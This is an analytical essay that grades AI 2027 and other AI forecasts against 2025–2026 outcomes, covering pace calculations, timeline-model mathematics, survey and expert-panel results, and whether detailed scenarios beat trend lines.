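Other predictions were much closer. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company's revenue would reach a rate of $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's had already reached $68 billion a year in the third quarter. It predicted that OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, would spend $40 billion on compute in 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion. It also predicted that AI would be speeding up research on AI software 1.9-fold by the end of the year. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's evidence, though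 their figure is for AI progress in general. If lower estimates of 1.3 to 1.45 are right, the speedup is well behind schedule.

Developers came close to the economic results the scenario predicted, but with much smaller training runs. The scenario overestimated how much compute companies would put into one model and underestimated what they could do with less. These errors partly cancelled out, which is easy to miss when looking only at the results.

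The AI Futures Project considers its early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was a miss. In it, China's government nationalises AI research and starts merging the country's developers into one group, with a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. As of August 2026, the project had seen no sign of this. Its prediction of China's technical position was about right, with the best Chinese models measured at about seven months behind rather than the predicted six.

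AI 2027 was also too optimistic about security. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain can defend itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI can do the same, because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents.

#### How the authors calculate "pace"

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the authors ask how fast the world is moving through their story. A simple version of the calculation is:

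pace = months needed in the scenario / months needed in reality

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months instead of two, so its valuation grew at about a third of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule.

In February 2026, the authors averaged such results, estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and shifted its dates to match. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, reaching that point takes 21/0.65 = 32 months, which moves the start to the end of 2027. The end of the takeoff moves from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the authors also allowed for slower growth in compute and staff,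 the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August, they estimated a pace of 70 to 90%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The overall number depends heavily on how they calculate it. Seven of the 15 predictions in the first grading were about compute. Averaging all 15 equally gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%. They preferred to average by category so that compute wouldn't count for nearly half the result. That is reasonable, but it changes the overall number by 10 to 20 points.

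The result also depends on the baseline. Progress on METR's time horizon at 80% reliability was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained a mistake.

The score for how much AI speeds up research was low because the authors had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before METR's experiment found that AI was slowing developers down. For example, if they thought the speed-up was 1.3 and predicted 1.5, while the true figure rose from 1.1 to 1.3, the real gain would equal the predicted one but look like no progress when measured from their mistaken starting point. One of the authors explained this in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts after an outside assessment cited their figure of 17%. In a separate reply, the AI Futures Project said that the grade was arguably too harsh.

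#### Why self-grading is a weakness

The authors publish their spreadsheet, admit the mistake in the graph and report results that make them look bad. But they already know the results when they choose which predictions to grade, how to measure them and how to combine the scores.

In August, they removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 because these were old. One of the removed predictions was that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Some of the increase from 65% to 70–90% may therefore come from changing what they graded.

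Their largest error was about public concern, which rose much less than they predicted, as measured by the poll question they had chosen. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters seldom look for a better measure when a prediction comes true. An outsider with no stake in the result could set the questions and weights before the next grading.

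### Objections to the timeline model

The AI Futures Project based the scenario's 2027 date partly on a model of METR's time horizon. One objection came from FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the forecast. The company had predicted that AI would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected to surpass the best human coders. Six months after publication, it cited an interview in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said the main obstacle for coding agents was "Actually making it work".

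The model's mathematics are a problem too. METR had found that the horizon was doubling every four months from 2024. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months and 15 take 32. The target of 15 doublings is 32 times as hard as the target of ten but takes only six months longer to reach, whereas with a steady doubling time it would take 20 months longer. Any number of doublings fits into 40 months. The predicted date therefore depends mostly on the 10% figure, which was a rough judgement, and hardly at all on how capable AI is now or which tasks it has to master.

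The authors have corrected some of this. In July 2025, they updated the model, which moved its median date back by 1.5 years. That December, they replaced the mistaken graph. They have since added other methods that don't rely on the time horizon. They also point out that when they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can come well before the median.

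In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November, both expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027. A shift of several years in nine months shows how little the earlier evidence constrained the date, even if they were right to update on what they learned.

### A plan is not a forecast

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which governments deliberately slow the growth of compute. Its dates therefore aren't evidence of how well the project forecasts.

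The plan still contains predictions about what would happen if governments followed it. According to a reader who quotes one of its footnotes, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even though governments severely limit AI progress and robot production. That is an average of 70% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. If governments adopted the limits and growth stayed at 5%, this prediction would be wrong.

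A reader commenting on the announcement of Plan A objects that its politics are underdeveloped. The reader says the plan depends on American leaders accepting by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China, and that it leaves out the possibility of the government taking over the AI companies. This is a fair concern, since the group's most clearly wrong prediction in *AI 2027* was about what the Chinese government would do, and Plan A requires that government to cooperate for years.

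### What surveys and trend lines got right

At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted in a survey where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how often the range did.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
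|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annual rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
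| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Two were almost exact, and the one large miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters ignored the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because it started from an outdated figure. Forecasters also expected revenue to triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even starting from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, they would have predicted only $19 billion.

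Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet the group still underestimated revenue. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. Those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. We therefore can't learn much about whether to trust a person's date for transformative AI from their forecast of next year's scores.

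Straight trend lines did worse when the pace changed. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, scores on its capabilities index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Extending the older line would have predicted only about half of the later gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests several curves by how well they predict data they weren't fitted to. It found that progress had sped up on the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but the evidence was weaker for a fourth measure.

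These measures may not confirm one another as well as they seem to. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that the speed-up in both the capabilities index and the time horizon could come from the same measurement problem. Researchers tend to design new benchmarks around what current models can almost do, and the units on both scales depend on modelling choices. Revenue doesn't have this problem, and it also grew faster than forecasters expected.

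Individual experts have also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviews the predictions she made in January for that year. Her forecast for the time horizon looked clearly too low by early March. By August she thought she had also been wrong to predict that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, although the case was ambiguous on closer inspection.

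#### Why expert panels give much later dates

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming this happens by 2100.

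Part of the gap between these dates and the AI Futures Project's comes from the question respondents were asked. If AI surpassed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but not the best therapists, the milestone would still be years away. But the two groups also disagree, since the AI Futures Project's dates for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work are much earlier than 2047.

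Past accuracy doesn't establish whose current forecasts are right. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well AI models would score in June 2022 on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. The best score rose from about 5% to 50%, far above even the high end of the forecasts. That is a reason to think such panels underestimate AI, but a panel that is too cautious about benchmarks could still be right that employers will take decades to replace people in every office job.

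Choosing between experts and superforecasters doesn't help much with forecasting either. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants from both groups. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's follow-up, scores them on 38 questions about AI and other risks that had answers by mid-2025, and finds the groups about equally accurate.

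### Do detailed scenarios beat trend lines?

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is the best evidence that published scenarios can be accurate, but people know about it largely because it turned out well. If 50 people had written scenarios that year, each with an independent 5% chance of looking this good by 2026, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Nobody has collected the scenarios that failed, but Kokotajlo says that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, expected artificial general intelligence to have arrived by now.

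In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he challenged anyone who later faulted his judgement to produce an equally detailed scenario from the same year that had done better. This is a reasonable defence of one forecaster, but it doesn't show how accurate detailed scenarios usually are.

*AI 2027* is a fairer test than the first scenario because many people were watching before anyone knew how it would turn out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that readers had noticed how well the first scenario was doing, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo, and he later founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. The sequel has held up reasonably well, though the project's own estimate of 70 to 90% is somewhat generous. Luck alone therefore doesn't explain Kokotajlo's record well.

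However, the AI Futures Project says the *AI 2027* forecasts we can check so far, those for 2025 and 2026, relied heavily on extending straight trend lines for compute, algorithms and benchmarks. From 2027 on, the story depends mainly on AI speeding up research, and the authors thought progress could be up to five times slower or faster than they described. Accuracy in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence about that part. METR's findings at Anthropic are more directly relevant, but they come from one company and most of the evidence is secret.

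Simple trend extrapolations have also been more accurate than scenarios for some quantities. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at half an order of magnitude a year predicts Astra's compute to within about 25%. *AI 2027* predicted that a model with more than four times Astra's compute would be finished the year before Astra.

Scenario writers have done better at predicting what kind of change comes next. Kokotajlo in 2021 and Aschenbrenner in June 2024 both expected developers to make models think for longer and act as agents, though no benchmark trend showed this at the time. They made this prediction by asking what existing models lacked and whether someone could supply it at little expense.

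Both approaches have failed most clearly on politics. Kokotajlo expected the internet to divide into ideological territories, Aschenbrenner expected leading companies to keep rivals from catching up, and *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI developers. No trend line covers decisions like these, which a few people can make or reverse in a week. The later chapters of *AI 2027* depend on such decisions much more than the chapters its authors have graded so far. In early 2027, for example, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, the US responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.
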